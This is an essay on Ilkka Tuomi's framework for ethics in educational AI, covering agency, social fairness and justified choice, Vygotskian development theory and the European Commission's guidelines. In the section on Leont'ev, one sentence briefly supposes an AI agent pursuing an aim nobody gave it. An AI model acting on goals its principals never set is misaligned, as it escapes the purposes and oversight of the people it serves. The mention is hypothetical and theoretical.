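# Ilkka Tuomi's framework for socio-developmental ethics in educational AI

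## Tuomi's complaint about AI ethics guidelines

Ilkka Tuomi's *A Framework for Socio-Developmental Ethics in Educational AI* is a ten-page paper on the ethics of using artificial intelligence in education. Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, presented it in January 2023 at the 56th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS). He argues that the many ethical frameworks for AI use a common vocabulary but lack a common theory. He proposes replacing them with a framework that ties AI to theories of education and human development and has three domains: agency, social fairness and justified choice.

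Tuomi is a theoretical physicist with a PhD from the University of Helsinki, where he specialised in knowledge management, according to the "la Caixa" Foundation's profile page, *Ilkka Tuomi*. He worked at the Nokia Research Center from 1987 to 2001 and studied innovation networks at Berkeley with the sociologist Manuel Castells, according to Inforte's speaker page, *Tuomi, Ilkka*. In 2002 he joined the Seville institute of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Since 2005 he has run Meaning Processing Ltd., an independent research company. The Joint Research Centre published his *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education* in 2018, and Tuomi, Cachia and Villar Onrubia (2023) wrote a report for it on emerging technologies in education. He has also advised the European Union on AI ethics, so he is close to the institutions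 that produce guidelines.

Educational AI, which Tuomi abbreviates as AIEd, covers AI systems for teaching, supporting, assessing or managing learners. *Ethical principles for artificial intelligence in education* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes intelligent tutoring systems as the most common and longest-researched form. These systems estimate what a learner knows and select tasks and feedback accordingly. Other examples are programs that mark essays and cameras that scan pupils' faces to take attendance or guess their mood.

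### How trustworthy-AI guidelines work

Much of the ethical guidance for such systems derives from general lists of principles, written for AI in any sector. The main European list is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a High-Level Expert Group published for the European Commission in 2019. The group worked from the general to the particular. It began with fundamental rights such as human dignity and the freedom of the individual, and named four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). From these it derived seven requirements, together with a practical checklist for assessing a system. Use of the guidelines is voluntary, as Knight, in *Understanding use of evidence in AI ethics guidelines development*, a 2025 review, notes. The seven requirements are:

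- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about the system, and a person can step in and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, withstands attack and does as little damage as possible when it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and controls its quality and who sees it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand the data, the system and the business model behind it.
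- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: a wide range of people can use the system, and it does not treat some groups worse than others.
- Societal and environmental wellbeing: developers and users consider the effects on society and nature, including energy use.
- Accountability: identifiable people answer for the system, open it to audit, report its harms and trade-offs, and offer redress.

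A school that wants to buy an essay-marking program would use this list to ask whether a teacher can change the mark, where the essays go and who can read them, and whether the program marks down pupils who write in a second language. The European Commission used the same seven headings in its 2022 guidelines for educators, which have since been revised as *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026).

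### A vocabulary without a theory

Many ethical frameworks for AI have appeared in recent years, and they use the same concepts: privacy, fairness, transparency, explainability, responsibility, risk and trustworthiness. Tuomi writes that their developers often justify these concepts by pointing to their wide use in similar frameworks and guidelines, but that there does not seem to be a coherent theory underlying them all. Theories of education and human development have so far had little effect on debates about AI ethics, and Tuomi thinks they become important once people use AI to teach and learn.

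The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose ten organisations publish guidelines and all ten include transparency. If each reached that conclusion independently, their agreement is decent evidence that transparency matters. But if nine copied it from the first, the ten documents give no more support than one, and anyone who counts them will overestimate how well grounded the principle is. Transparency may still be a good principle, but the count doesn't show why it matters or how much it matters compared with other things.

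This complaint doesn't quite fit the 2019 guidelines, because the expert group based them on fundamental rights. A defender could fairly say that rights with centuries of law and argument behind them are a better foundation than a citation to someone else's list. But the foundation is thin in one respect that matters for schools, because rights to dignity and freedom apply to everyone alike and leave open what it means for a child to develop well or what a school should try to do.

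Nguyen and colleagues provide a clear example of building principles out of existing guidelines. Their article came out a few months before Tuomi's paper, and they wanted to find out whether international bodies agree on the ethics of educational AI. They took six documents from UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission and the European Parliament, read them repeatedly, noted recurring terms and definitions, and sorted these into 39 categories, or codes. They then grouped the codes into seven principles:

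1. governance and stewardship
2. transparency and accountability
3. sustainability and proportionality
4. privacy
5. security and safety
6. inclusiveness
7. human-centred AI

These look a good deal like the Commission's seven requirements. They would, since the Commission's 2019 guidelines were one of the six inputs.

In their coding, Nguyen and colleagues found transparency, data privacy, fairness and inclusiveness in all six documents. They found learner agency in three, and the role of the teacher, lifelong learning and children's privacy in only two each, even though three of the six documents deal specifically with education. If wide use justifies a concept, the concepts closest to teaching have the weakest justification.

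Nguyen and colleagues do use theory. To explain human autonomy, for instance, they borrow a definition from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who describe it as the capacity to live by one's own motivation, free of deception or manipulation. But the theory explains a principle that the coding had already produced, and it plays no visible part in deciding between principles. As a result, disputes can go unresolved, as in their discussion of student data. They find a valid argument that students should own the data, since students provide it, and a plausible argument that schools and universities may use it, since their systems recorded it. Their principle requires "clarity of data ownership", which both sides can accept without settling the dispute.

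### Where principles collide

The lack of a theory matters in disputes like this one. Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI in Education*, collected several more from people who build educational AI. Mutlu Cukurova of University College London suggested that teachers might prefer a less accurate system whose decisions they can follow to a perfectly accurate one whose decisions they can't. Ethics guidelines list both accuracy and transparency, but a list alone gives a school no way to decide how many wrong diagnoses of a pupil's difficulties it should accept in return for an explanation.

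Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University raised a harder case. If well-prepared and poorly prepared students get the same lesson and the gap between them grows, was the lesson unethical? It treated everyone the same, which is fair in one sense, but it increased inequality, which is unfair in another. Choosing between these senses requires a view of what a school owes its pupils, such as a minimum level for everyone or as much progress as each can make, and any such view is already a theory of education, however rough.

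New cases pose a different problem for the guidelines. Holmes and colleagues list as an open question the ethical consequences of encouraging students to work alone with AI software instead of with teachers or in groups. If the software is accurate, secure, unbiased and open to inspection, a school could meet almost every requirement and still not know whether a child who learns fractions alone with it misses something important. The wellbeing requirement might cover this, but only after somebody has said what is good for a developing child.

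Holmes and colleagues had also noticed the gap. They argued that the ethics of educational AI has to address the purpose of learning, the choice of teaching method, the role of teachers and access to education, as well as data and computation. As a first step towards an ethics specific to the field, they surveyed its leading researchers. They invited 60 people, chosen mainly by citations and reputation, with some promising younger researchers included, and sent each up to three reminders. Seventeen people completed the questionnaire, which had ten open questions. All agreed to have their names attached to their answers, and six became co-authors.

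The respondents broadly agreed that their field pays too little attention to ethics; only one disagreed outright, and four were undecided. Asked for the most important ethical issues, nine of the 17 explicitly mentioned data. Asked later what sets educational AI apart from other uses of AI, most described general concerns such as consent, transparency and biased algorithms as they appear in schools. Issues specific to the ethics of education came up much less often, and only a few people mentioned the choice of teaching method. Several said they had no framework to work with, and Aleven wrote that "very few of us are trained in ethics".

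The sample is small and self-selected, since 43 of the 60 never completed the questionnaire, and it contains no schoolteachers or pupils as such. Still, it fits Tuomi's picture rather well, because leading specialists in educational AI, answering freely, mostly used the general vocabulary. Holmes and colleagues concluded that the field needed a multidisciplinary approach and robust guidelines. Tuomi goes further, because on his account more guidelines of the usual kind would have the same central gap.

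Before Tuomi, the researchers Robert Aiken and Richard Epstein had also based an ethics of educational AI on an idea of the whole person. In 2000 they proposed that such technology should never diminish a student along any basic dimension of being human, whether ethical, aesthetic, social, intellectual or physical, and should enhance at least one. Holmes and colleagues report that the field never widely adopted these guidelines. Tuomi's claim that developmental thinking has had little impact therefore holds up, but the cause can't be that nobody had proposed such an approach.

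### How guideline writers justify their choices

Simon Knight's review in *Computers and Education Open* is the best available check on Tuomi's complaint. Knight, of the University of Technology Sydney, asked how people develop ethics guidelines and what evidence they use. Between January and May 2023 he searched academic databases, the websites of scholarly societies and four earlier reviews of AI guidelines. From 592 items he selected 47 sets of guidelines, some on AI and some on education or research more broadly, and recorded what their writers disclosed about their methods.

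Of the 47 sets of guidelines, 37 include a statement about how the writers developed them, often only a paragraph or two long. In 33 sets the writers described the evidence behind the guidelines as a whole, but in only 14 did they describe evidence for the principles they had selected, which is consistent with Tuomi's complaint. Knight found just three cases of commissioned theory, where an ethicist, philosopher or lawyer applies a body of thought to the problem. He concluded that there is no well-established model for developing ethics guidelines.

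That is substantial support, though it has limits. Knight recorded what the documents contain, and he warns against reading his counts as a judgement on how well the writers worked. A committee may have had a theory and left it out of the final text. He also did all the searching and coding alone. But he excluded bare lists of principles, which are presumably the documents the complaint fits best, so a wider sample might well have supported it more strongly.

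One of Knight's findings counts against Tuomi's complaint. The most common method in the sample was consultation, with stakeholders in 19 cases and with experts in 16. People who consult teachers or the public are doing more than copying their predecessors, even if they end up with the same words. Tuomi wrote that authors "often" justify their concepts by pointing to how widely they are used, but Knight's figures don't measure how often this happens.

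Knight also found that in the AI guidelines he examined closely, the writers mostly treat ethics as a matter of getting the greatest benefit from AI, which leaves little room for the option of not using it. A school has that option with every product it is offered, and to weigh it, the school needs some idea of what education is for.

Others have since moved in a similar direction to Tuomi. *Situated AI ethics* (2026) rejects universal, principle-based frameworks for education and builds on cultural-historical activity theory, a tradition in psychology that explains thinking through shared activity with tools.

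### The case for agreement without a theory

A serious reply to this complaint is that agreement can be worth having even when nobody can name the theory behind it. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO agreed to a common standard on the ethics of AI. Those governments disagree about religion, markets and the role of the state, and they probably couldn't agree on one theory of human development. Nguyen and colleagues value this kind of common ground as a base for further work, while acknowledging that there is no consensus on the best ethical theory. A head teacher who has to decide this term whether to use an essay-marking program can't wait for that consensus.

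The reply also has a democratic side. Knight adapts requirements for good guidelines from a European research project. One is that norms should arise from engagement with stakeholders and have their support, and another is that guideline writers should consider how far to allow for different ethical approaches. On this view, a list that teachers, parents and officials have argued over, even an untidy one, is a better basis for rules about other people's children than a theory that one expert selects.

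This seems right as a defence of adopting such lists. Negotiated agreement among many governments is also much better evidence than repetition from one document to the next. But it doesn't help Aleven with his lesson, because everyone who signed up to fairness may have understood it differently. Tuomi's alternative relies on educational theories, which conflict with one another at least as much as guidelines do. A developmental theory is worth adding only if it settles such cases better than a sensible teacher with a checklist would.

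## Human development and learner agency

General guidelines for AI mostly protect people as they already are. When a bank uses AI to decide on a loan, the test is whether the system respects the abilities, wants and rights the applicant already has. Afterwards the applicant may be richer or poorer but is much the same person. But when an eight-year-old spends three years with an AI reading tutor, the software affects how well she reads, whether she reads for pleasure and what she does when she gets stuck. Anyone judging the software therefore has to consider the person it helps her become.

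This makes some ordinary tests unreliable. Suppose the tutor gives constant praise and small rewards, and after three years the pupil says she likes learning that way. Her approval is weak evidence for the method, because the tutor helped shape the tastes she judges it by. But good teaching also changes tastes. A woman may be grateful at twenty that her parents made her practise the violin at seven, when she couldn't have understood why it was worth doing. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for a deliberate version of this, in which a person works towards a value they don't yet fully grasp. To distinguish the violin lessons from the reward scheme, a school needs an account of good development, which respect for the child's existing preferences can't supply.

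Educational AI differs from other uses of AI only in degree, since social media and search engines also change the people who use them. Tuomi accepts this, writing that a developmental view of ethics emerges naturally in education but has important implications beyond it.

### Vygotsky's account of learning

In *Beyond Mastery*, a commentary in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Tuomi (2023) contrasts two views of learning. B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who promoted teaching machines, thought that people acquire behaviour bit by bit through reinforcement. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that the mind develops through qualitative change, driven by practical action and help from other people. For example, learning what a noun is lets a child think about words themselves for the first time, whereas learning ten new words only adds to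 what she knows.

Tuomi uses the number two as an example. For a small child it may stand for two fingers, while a mathematics professor may think of an integer or a set. Both will say that one and one make two, so a test that records only right answers would not distinguish between them. This is a problem for the learner model, an intelligent tutoring system's estimate of the pupil, because the designer decides in advance which items it covers. If learning changes the concepts through which a pupil sees the whole subject, the model can track her progress through those items but miss the most important change.

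This kind of change needs tools. Vygotsky gave more weight than the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget to what a culture has accumulated, such as number systems, maps and above all language, which he thought makes adult forms of thinking possible. On this basis, Tuomi, Cachia and Villar-Onrubia (2023) suggest in their Joint Research Centre report, *On the Futures of Technology in Education*, that the intelligence of large language models may matter less in education than their capacity to transform human intelligence.

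Development also depends on other people. Vygotsky's zone of proximal development is the range of thinking that a child can manage with guidance from someone more capable, but not yet alone. For example, a boy might be unable to plan an argument for an essay by himself. His teacher asks what somebody who disagreed would say, and with that prompt he finds a decent counterargument. Some months later, he asks himself the same question. If she had written the counterargument for him, the essay would have been just as good, but he would probably have gained much less.

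Vygotsky's theory gives a school some reason to worry about a child who learns fractions alone with software, because she may miss the explaining and arguing through which other people's questions become her own. Tuomi and colleagues warn that personalised systems may cut learners out of social interactions that are crucial for their education and later lives. But the theory can't settle whether the more capable partner has to be human. Tuomi and colleagues treat this question as open, and propose looking for arrangements in which pupil, teacher and parent all work with the AI.

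Other developmental theories would lead to different design advice. A post published by NORRAG, an education policy network, presents a framework called Developmentally Aligned Design, which bases AI design on what children can see, hear, remember and understand. This helps designers decide, for example, how long an instruction a five-year-old can follow. But a designer who relied on it alone would fit the software to the child's present abilities, whereas Vygotsky would have the designer aim at abilities that are about to emerge.

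Vygotsky's ideas are difficult to apply to AI because he regarded tools as part of thinking. The obvious test of development is to see what a pupil can do without help, but mathematicians, for example, aren't judged by what they can do without paper. Tuomi and colleagues suggest that researchers may in future need to study the "technology-augmented learner", and they point to spell-checkers for dyslexic students as a precedent. A pupil who writes well only with AI may have developed as a writer, or she may just have a good tool. Which is true probably depends on whether she is in charge of the writing, which means knowing what she wants to say and being able to reject a fluent paragraph that doesn't express it.

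### Why, what and how

Vygotsky's colleague Aleksei Leont'ev offers a way to describe being in charge by analysing what people do on three levels. An activity has a motive, an act has a goal, and an operation is the routine way of carrying out an act in the given conditions. If a pupil writes to the council to stop it closing the local library, saving the library is the activity, drafting a paragraph about opening hours is an act, and spelling and typing are operations. If she writes the same letter for a mark, the acts and operations may be identical, but the activity is different, and she may learn something different.

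In *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi places data-driven AI, which learns patterns from examples, on the level of operations. He says it represents the current products of human practice but cannot represent the "why", or what Aristotle called a final cause. He concludes that it is futile to look for ethical AI inside a system or its algorithms, apart from the social practice around it.

The premise fits the AI agents of 2026 poorly. An agent can take a goal, divide it into steps, choose tools, check the results and change the plan when a step fails. In Leont'ev's terms those are acts. Tuomi had also weakened the premise in 2023, when he and his Joint Research Centre colleagues wrote that language models, if asked, can explain what they are doing and why, though the explanations may be wrong, as people's may be. An agent that plans an algebra course can describe why a pupil wants to learn algebra and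 adjust the lessons to suit, so the claim that it can't represent the why is too strong.

Activity theory, the tradition that grew out of Leont'ev's work, holds that technology has no motives of its own, so the algebra agent serves the purposes of the pupil, the school or the company that built it. An agent that reliably pursued an aim nobody had given it would be a serious problem for this view. Actor-network theory, a rival approach in sociology, treats human and technical actors symmetrically. Tuomi and colleagues asked how both theories should change when people and AI share agency, but didn't answer.

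At least part of Tuomi's conclusion can hold without the premise. An AI tutor that gives hints but never full answers may work very well in a class where the teacher follows up the hints. But a pupil with nobody to ask at home and homework due in an hour may learn from it mainly that she is bad at mathematics. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so inspecting it could not show which effect it will have. *Situated AI ethics*, which builds on the same tradition, similarly concludes that people negotiate ethical practice in particular situations and that compliance alone doesn't produce it. It also points out that teachers often end up as moral gatekeepers for AI without adequate support.

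"Futile" is still too strong, because a tutor that leaks private messages or invents historical facts is worse in almost any classroom, and engineers can reduce both faults by changing the system. Tuomi and colleagues are more moderate about alignment, the attempt to make AI act on human values or preferences. They argue that any technical definition of alignment must eventually rest on ethical and political theories about how people express values and how a society takes them into account. If so, work on the algorithm is still worth doing, but it is not enough by itself.

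### Agency as a capability

Agency is the first domain of Tuomi's framework, and Tuomi lists capability development among the paper's keywords. Tuomi and colleagues cite the paper for the view that developing agency can be a central and sustainable objective of education. In their own report, they go further and say that it can be seen as education's ultimate goal. They describe agency both as the capability for informed and heedful action and as what a person is free to do and achieve in pursuit of goals and values the person considers important.

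The second description comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They judge people's situations by what those people are really free to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, two pupils who drop physics look the same in a school's enrolment figures, even if one dropped it because she prefers history and the other because nobody taught her enough mathematics to continue.

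Sen also stressed that people differ in how well they can turn resources into action, depending on their own characteristics, their relations with others, and their culture and its norms. For example, a pupil who notices when she is confused can learn a lot from an AI tutor that a classmate uses only to finish the worksheet.

Tuomi and colleagues treat agency as a developmental outcome, which matters for the oversight that the European guidelines ask for under their first requirement, human agency. On their account, whether someone "in the loop" can act as an agent depends on what they have learned and on whether the people and rules around them let them use it. Many discussions of AI governance instead assume that a person who can overrule a system is able to use that power. A nine-year-old with an override button formally controls her AI tutor, but she may not know when to press it. An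 adult official who approves an algorithm's recommendations without understanding them is in much the same position. The theory therefore seems useful beyond schools, because it directs attention to the overseer's training and standing as well as to the means of overriding the system.

The report's practical example is the open learner model, which learners can inspect and sometimes edit. Traditional tutoring systems don't show pupils their learner models, but researchers have experimented with open ones since the 1990s. A pupil might find that the system rates her as weak on negative numbers, remember that she misread two of the questions, and correct the estimate. She gains some power over the machine. She also practises judging her own knowledge, which Tuomi and colleagues care about more than the correction. On their reading, Vygotsky, Piaget and the American philosopher John Dewey all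 saw learning as the development of intelligence and of the capacity to control it. They give mastery of content an important but supporting role.

A pupil needs some self-knowledge to correct the model sensibly. Pupils who are bad at judging their own work could make the estimates worse, but they also most need practice at judging it. A teacher could help by going through the model with the pupil, which applies Vygotsky's zone of proximal development to self-assessment.

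One might also doubt that agency is enough as an ultimate goal. A successful fraudster plans ahead, adapts to setbacks and pursues goals he values. Requiring agency to be "heedful" may exclude him, but only if that includes heeding other people, in which case the goal is more than the freedom to pursue one's own ends.

### Fixed outcomes and personal ones

Much educational AI pursues a narrower aim, which Tuomi traces in *Beyond Mastery* to the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In Bloom's mastery learning, a teacher checks pupils' work as they go, uses their errors to choose extra help for each one, and tries to bring them all to a common standard. This is difficult for one teacher with thirty pupils. Tuomi thinks much of the research on educational AI over recent decades can be seen as an attempt to solve this problem with software.

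Tuomi's objection concerns what efficiency means. A process is efficient if it turns inputs into a given output with little waste, and waste is whatever has no value. So someone must choose the output before anyone can call a tutor efficient. If the output is correct answers on fractions, a pupil who stops to ask why anyone would divide by a fraction counts as wasting time. Her question may be valuable mathematical thinking, but the designer gave the software no way to count it.

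Tuomi doesn't blame all of this on Bloom. Bloom's objectives could include creativity and analysis, and he left teachers to decide what pupils should master. But many tutoring systems represent knowledge as a set of statements that a pupil either knows or doesn't. Tuomi thinks this easily produces the small, patchy segments that the education researcher Thomas Guskey criticised as a misreading of Bloom. The approach has had some success in mathematics, where concepts build on one another and a program can represent statements as true or false.

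Governments increasingly want schools to develop creativity, conscientiousness and social skills, but Tuomi argues that many of these are rooted in personality. It is unclear how far anyone can teach them once children have started school, or what maximising them would mean. In 2022 he proposed a moratorium on using data about such skills in machine learning until researchers had clarified the implications. That seems a sensible precaution, because a six-year-old's perseverance score might reflect her temperament more than anything her school can change.

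For an account of what the outcomes should be, Tuomi turns to the educational theorist Gert Biesta. Biesta observes that people can learn anywhere, and that education exists so that they learn particular things for particular reasons. He distinguishes three purposes:

- Qualification: people gain the knowledge, skills and dispositions that equip them to do certain things.
- Socialisation: people become part of existing traditions, cultures and ways of doing things.
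- Subjectification: people come to exist as subjects in their own right, who act and don't merely fit in.

An AI writing tool might raise a pupil's marks and teach her the conventions of a formal essay while leaving her with no opinion of her own. It would then serve qualification and socialisation but not subjectification. Tuomi thinks subjectification may become a major purpose of education when AI makes knowledge and expertise widely available, and he links it to the capability approach. Socialisation partly answers the problem of the fraudster, since it brings in other people and their claims.

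Tuomi therefore proposes personalising the outcomes of learning as well as the path. Ordinary personalised learning gives each pupil a different path to the same outcomes. Under his proposal, an intelligent tutoring system would support and complement the abilities a particular person needs for learning and wellbeing, and the content would be secondary.

There are good reasons not to let educational outcomes differ for every pupil. A common standard lets parents see when a school has failed to teach their child to read, whereas a school with personal outcomes could describe the failure as a different path. Closing gaps in achievement, which was Bloom's purpose, also requires a shared measure. Tuomi insists that society must negotiate the objectives of education in an essentially political process, because otherwise efficient tools become instruments of domination. It's hard to see how a society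 could negotiate outcomes and also let them differ for every pupil. A six-year-old also can't choose her own outcomes, so an adult or a recommendation system would choose for her.

The capability approach suggests a compromise. Reading, arithmetic and the ability to check one's own work open up almost any later choice, so a society could reasonably require them of everyone. Pupils could then choose more of their own outcomes as they got older. This would give content more weight than Tuomi's proposal does. Vygotsky's higher forms of thinking always involve some content, and Tuomi himself calls knowledge building a necessary precondition for them.

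### Effects over years

To judge AI by the person it helps to form, schools need evidence that covers years. In *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, Sadki (2026) reports from an OECD event that AI may improve task performance while undermining learning. Even tests of learning usually cover only course content. A school would also want to know whether long-term users of an AI tutor start work without prompting, notice their own mistakes and attempt subjects they would once have avoided. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) proposes a wider assessment of this kind, covering cognition, agency, emotion and ethics.

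Such evidence will take years to gather. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in the late 2030s, and by then developers will have replaced her first AI tutor many times. Schools have to decide sooner, so they will need early signs, such as whether a pupil asks for better help as the term goes on or just more help.

Educational AI also changes teachers. Marking homework is tedious, but teachers learn from it what pupils have misunderstood and how they feel about the subject. Tuomi and colleagues warn that fully automating grading can damage a teacher's capacity to teach. A school that measured only the hours saved would miss this damage.

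In an August 2025 interview with the "la Caixa" Foundation, Tuomi said that people know very little about how AI technologies affect cognitive development, and don't yet know whether the effect is positive or negative. He said the central role of education is to develop human agency, "our ability to make decisions and act with purpose". He also named an emancipatory, a conservative and a qualifying role, which correspond closely to Biesta's three purposes. He called the idea that AI will revolutionise education through personalised learning outdated, because it treats education as the transfer of a book's content into a student's head. He preferred uses such as helping students think and express themselves while they write an essay.

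By then he was also applying the idea of agency to institutions. Teachers have very little agency over AI, he said in the interview, because large companies control it and people fear being left behind. In his view, culture and politics used to determine the curriculum, but that democratic process has broken down. He proposes that people decide for themselves how to use the technology, and that teachers get time to learn about it without pressure. Stockholm University's *Towards a political epistemology and ontology of learning in AI & Education* (2025) lists democracy among the themes of a lecture he was due to give that September. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) share the underlying concern, writing in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* that the use of generative AI increasingly challenges human agency.

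This political turn shows a limit of the open learner model. If a school gets its AI tutor from a large company on terms it can't change, a pupil who edits her learner model controls only a small part of what shapes her. She has no say in which subjects the tutor covers, what counts as progress or whether her class uses it at all.

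## Social fairness, justified choice and the European guidelines

Schools and governments decide which children get which opportunities and which software a class will use, and a pupil can't do much with her own agency if they decide badly. The other two domains of Tuomi's framework are social fairness and justified choice. The abstract of his paper doesn't define them, but the European Commission's *Ethical guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and data* (2022), published for teachers and school leaders about ten weeks before he presented the paper, define two very similar terms. Tuomi may use the terms somewhat differently.

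### Fairness as access to opportunity

According to the European Commission, fairness "relates to everyone being treated fairly in the social organisation", which is circular. The rest of the definition is more useful. The Commission wants clear processes that give all users equal access to opportunity, and its definition includes equity, inclusion, non-discrimination and a fair distribution of rights and responsibilities.

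This is broader than the fairness that engineers usually test for, which is whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose a program recommends pupils for advanced mathematics, and its predictions are equally accurate for rich and poor children. If the poor children went to worse primary schools, the program will correctly predict that fewer of them would cope, so it will recommend fewer of them. It passes the engineers' test but carries an earlier disadvantage into the next stage of school. The European Commission's revised *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) include a similar warning that an adaptive system may keep a pupil from harder tasks if it sets her level from past performance alone.

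The capability approach gives a reason to prefer the broader idea, because pupils who differ in what they can do with the same software don't get the same opportunities from it. It also helps with Vincent Aleven's puzzle about the lesson that treats all pupils alike but widens the gap between them. Martha Nussbaum's version sets a minimum level of each central capability that everyone should reach. By that standard, the lesson is unfair if the weaker pupils leave without the mathematics they need for later choices. If they all reach that level and the strongest go further, the wider gap is much less troubling. People will disagree about where to set the minimum, but that is a definite question.

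### Scoring children's character

In *Artificial intelligence, 21st century competences, and socio-emotional learning in education* (2022), Tuomi proposed a moratorium that would cover data about "21st-century competences" and social and emotional skills. He calls these "non-epistemic competence components", meaning roughly the parts of competence other than knowledge, and warns that using data-driven AI to model and measure them could cause major social challenges. In his subtitle, he asks whether this is "more than high-risk", alluding to the category of closely regulated systems in the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

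The article's abstract doesn't mention social fairness or describe how the harm would happen, but one way is easy to imagine. If perseverance is largely a matter of personality, an AI system that scores five-year-olds for it may predict their later results quite well, and schools would then want to use the score. A girl with a low score might get easier tasks, which would give her less practice at persevering, and she might score low again at ten. Removing bias from the system wouldn't help her, and a more accurate score could be worse for her because adults would trust it more.

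There are decent arguments for early scores. Teachers already form impressions of this kind, with all their prejudices, whereas parents can at least see and challenge a score, and an early score might get a child some help. But a teacher's impression tends to fade when the child moves to another class, while a digital record can follow her for years. A moratorium on machine learning with such data also wouldn't stop a teacher from noticing that a child gives up easily and helping her.

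The AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the related practice of using AI to infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission, this rules out software that infers students' interest or attention, but a school may track students' eye movements in an online exam if the system doesn't infer emotions from them. Perseverance isn't obviously an emotion, so a score based on how often a child retries a problem probably falls outside the ban. If the score steered the child's learning, the system would probably count as high-risk. Its provider could still sell it, but would have to assess the risks, use good data, keep logs and provide for human oversight.

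### Choices that people can examine

The European Commission defines justified choice as the use of "knowledge, facts, and data" to justify the collective choices of people with a stake in a school. It says this requires transparency, explainability and joint decisions. Transparency usually concerns a system, but under justified choice the people who decide to use the system also owe the others a reason for their decision.

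In one of the Commission's examples, a school that uses enrolment data to plan classes and budgets is considering whether to use earlier grades and standardised tests to set targets for its students and predict their success in each subject. The school could explain the algorithm perfectly and still have no good answer to a parent who asks why a prediction should determine her son's target at all. The Commission highlights three questions for this case, about who monitors the results, whether sensitive data stays anonymous, and how the school evaluates the system in light of the key values of education. None is about whether students or parents had a say in the targets.

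Tuomi and colleagues connect transparency to agency, because people need explanations to act in an informed way. They observe that AI engineers often treat explainability as access to data, and suggest that it would be more productive to start from the development of agency. For example, if a ministry published sixty pages of technical documentation about its school admissions system, most parents would be no better able to appeal. A single page would disclose much less but help them more if it explained what counted against their child and named someone to call.

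European law now partly provides for this. Under the AI Act, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right belongs to an individual and applies after the decision, whereas justified choice would also involve parents, teachers and pupils while they can still stop the school from buying the system.

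However, knowledge and participation can conflict. Most parents at a school might want software that the evidence suggests is useless, or reject software that would help a minority of pupils a good deal. The Commission's definition includes both evidence and shared decisions but gives no rule for choosing between them. *Situated AI ethics*, which compares seven national cases, emphasises local negotiation. That is a reason to let schools differ, but a local majority can be wrong, and the pupils harmed by its decision may be too young to object.

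### What "humanity" adds

The European Commission's fourth consideration in 2022 was humanity, which doesn't match the name of any of Tuomi's three domains. It covers people's identity, integrity and dignity, as well as wellbeing, safety, social cohesion and "meaningful contact". The Commission says we should respect people for their intrinsic value and not treat them as data objects or as means to an end.

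Whether the ethics is based on agency or on intrinsic value matters most for people whose agency will always be limited. The Commission defines human agency as a person's capability "to become a competent member of society" who can determine their life choices and take responsibility for their actions. A child with a severe intellectual disability may never do much of this. If the ethics were based only on agency, it would be hard to explain why she deserves as much care as anyone else, whereas intrinsic value would justify that care whatever she becomes.

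Humanity also covers contact between people. If each pupil in a school worked alone with excellent software, became very capable, had the same opportunities as everyone else and agreed to the arrangement, the school would do well on agency, fairness and justified choice, but its pupils might still be lonely. This concern seems to lie behind one of the Commission's more unusual questions, which is whether an AI system clearly signals that its social interaction is simulated and that it has no capacity for feeling or empathy.

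Tuomi's framework may have room for all this. Nussbaum bases her list of capabilities on human dignity and includes affiliation, the ability to live with and care about others. But a school leader who saw only the three headings could easily overlook it.

### How the two texts are related

Three of the Commission's four considerations match Tuomi's three domains almost exactly. Fairness and agency appear in many lists of AI principles, but "justified choice" is an unusual phrase, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

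The European Commission set up an expert group on AI and data in education in July 2021. The group had 25 members, according to ENETOSH, a European network for education and training in safety and health, and part of its job was to provide an ethical background for the guidelines. It worked from 8 July 2021 to 14 June 2022 (IEU Monitoring, 2022). In the guidelines' acknowledgements, the Commission thanks 25 people by name, but Tuomi isn't one of them. It also credits unnamed consultants associated with the firm ECORYS with leading the work.

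The guidelines don't mention Tuomi, and his abstract doesn't mention them. It's unclear from the dates who had the idea first, because researchers usually finish conference papers months before presenting them. Tuomi and his colleagues thank two members of the expert group, Duuk Baten and Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, among other outside experts, for their help with the 2023 report. So Tuomi had some contact with members of the group by then, but this isn't evidence that he influenced the guidelines or that the group influenced him. Both could also have drawn on an earlier source.

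### What the 2026 edition changed

The Commission finished revising the guidelines in November 2025, after generative AI had spread through schools and the AI Act had become law. Seven of the original 25 experts took part in the revision, in its working group or its steering group. The new edition has five considerations:

| Tuomi's domains | Commission, 2022 | Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Human agency | Part of human dignity |
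| Social fairness | Fairness | Fairness |
| Justified choice | Justified choice | Justified choice |
| No separate domain | Humanity | Human dignity |
| No separate domain | No separate consideration | Trust/trustworthiness |
| No separate domain | No separate consideration | Academic integrity |

The European Commission kept the definitions of fairness and justified choice almost word for word. It made agency one part of human dignity, alongside privacy and autonomy, and dropped the definition of agency as the capability to become a competent member of society. The definition now presents agency as something a person already has and others must respect, and no longer includes the idea that education develops it. The Commission says it explains its changes to the ethical considerations, but it gives no reason for this one in that section.

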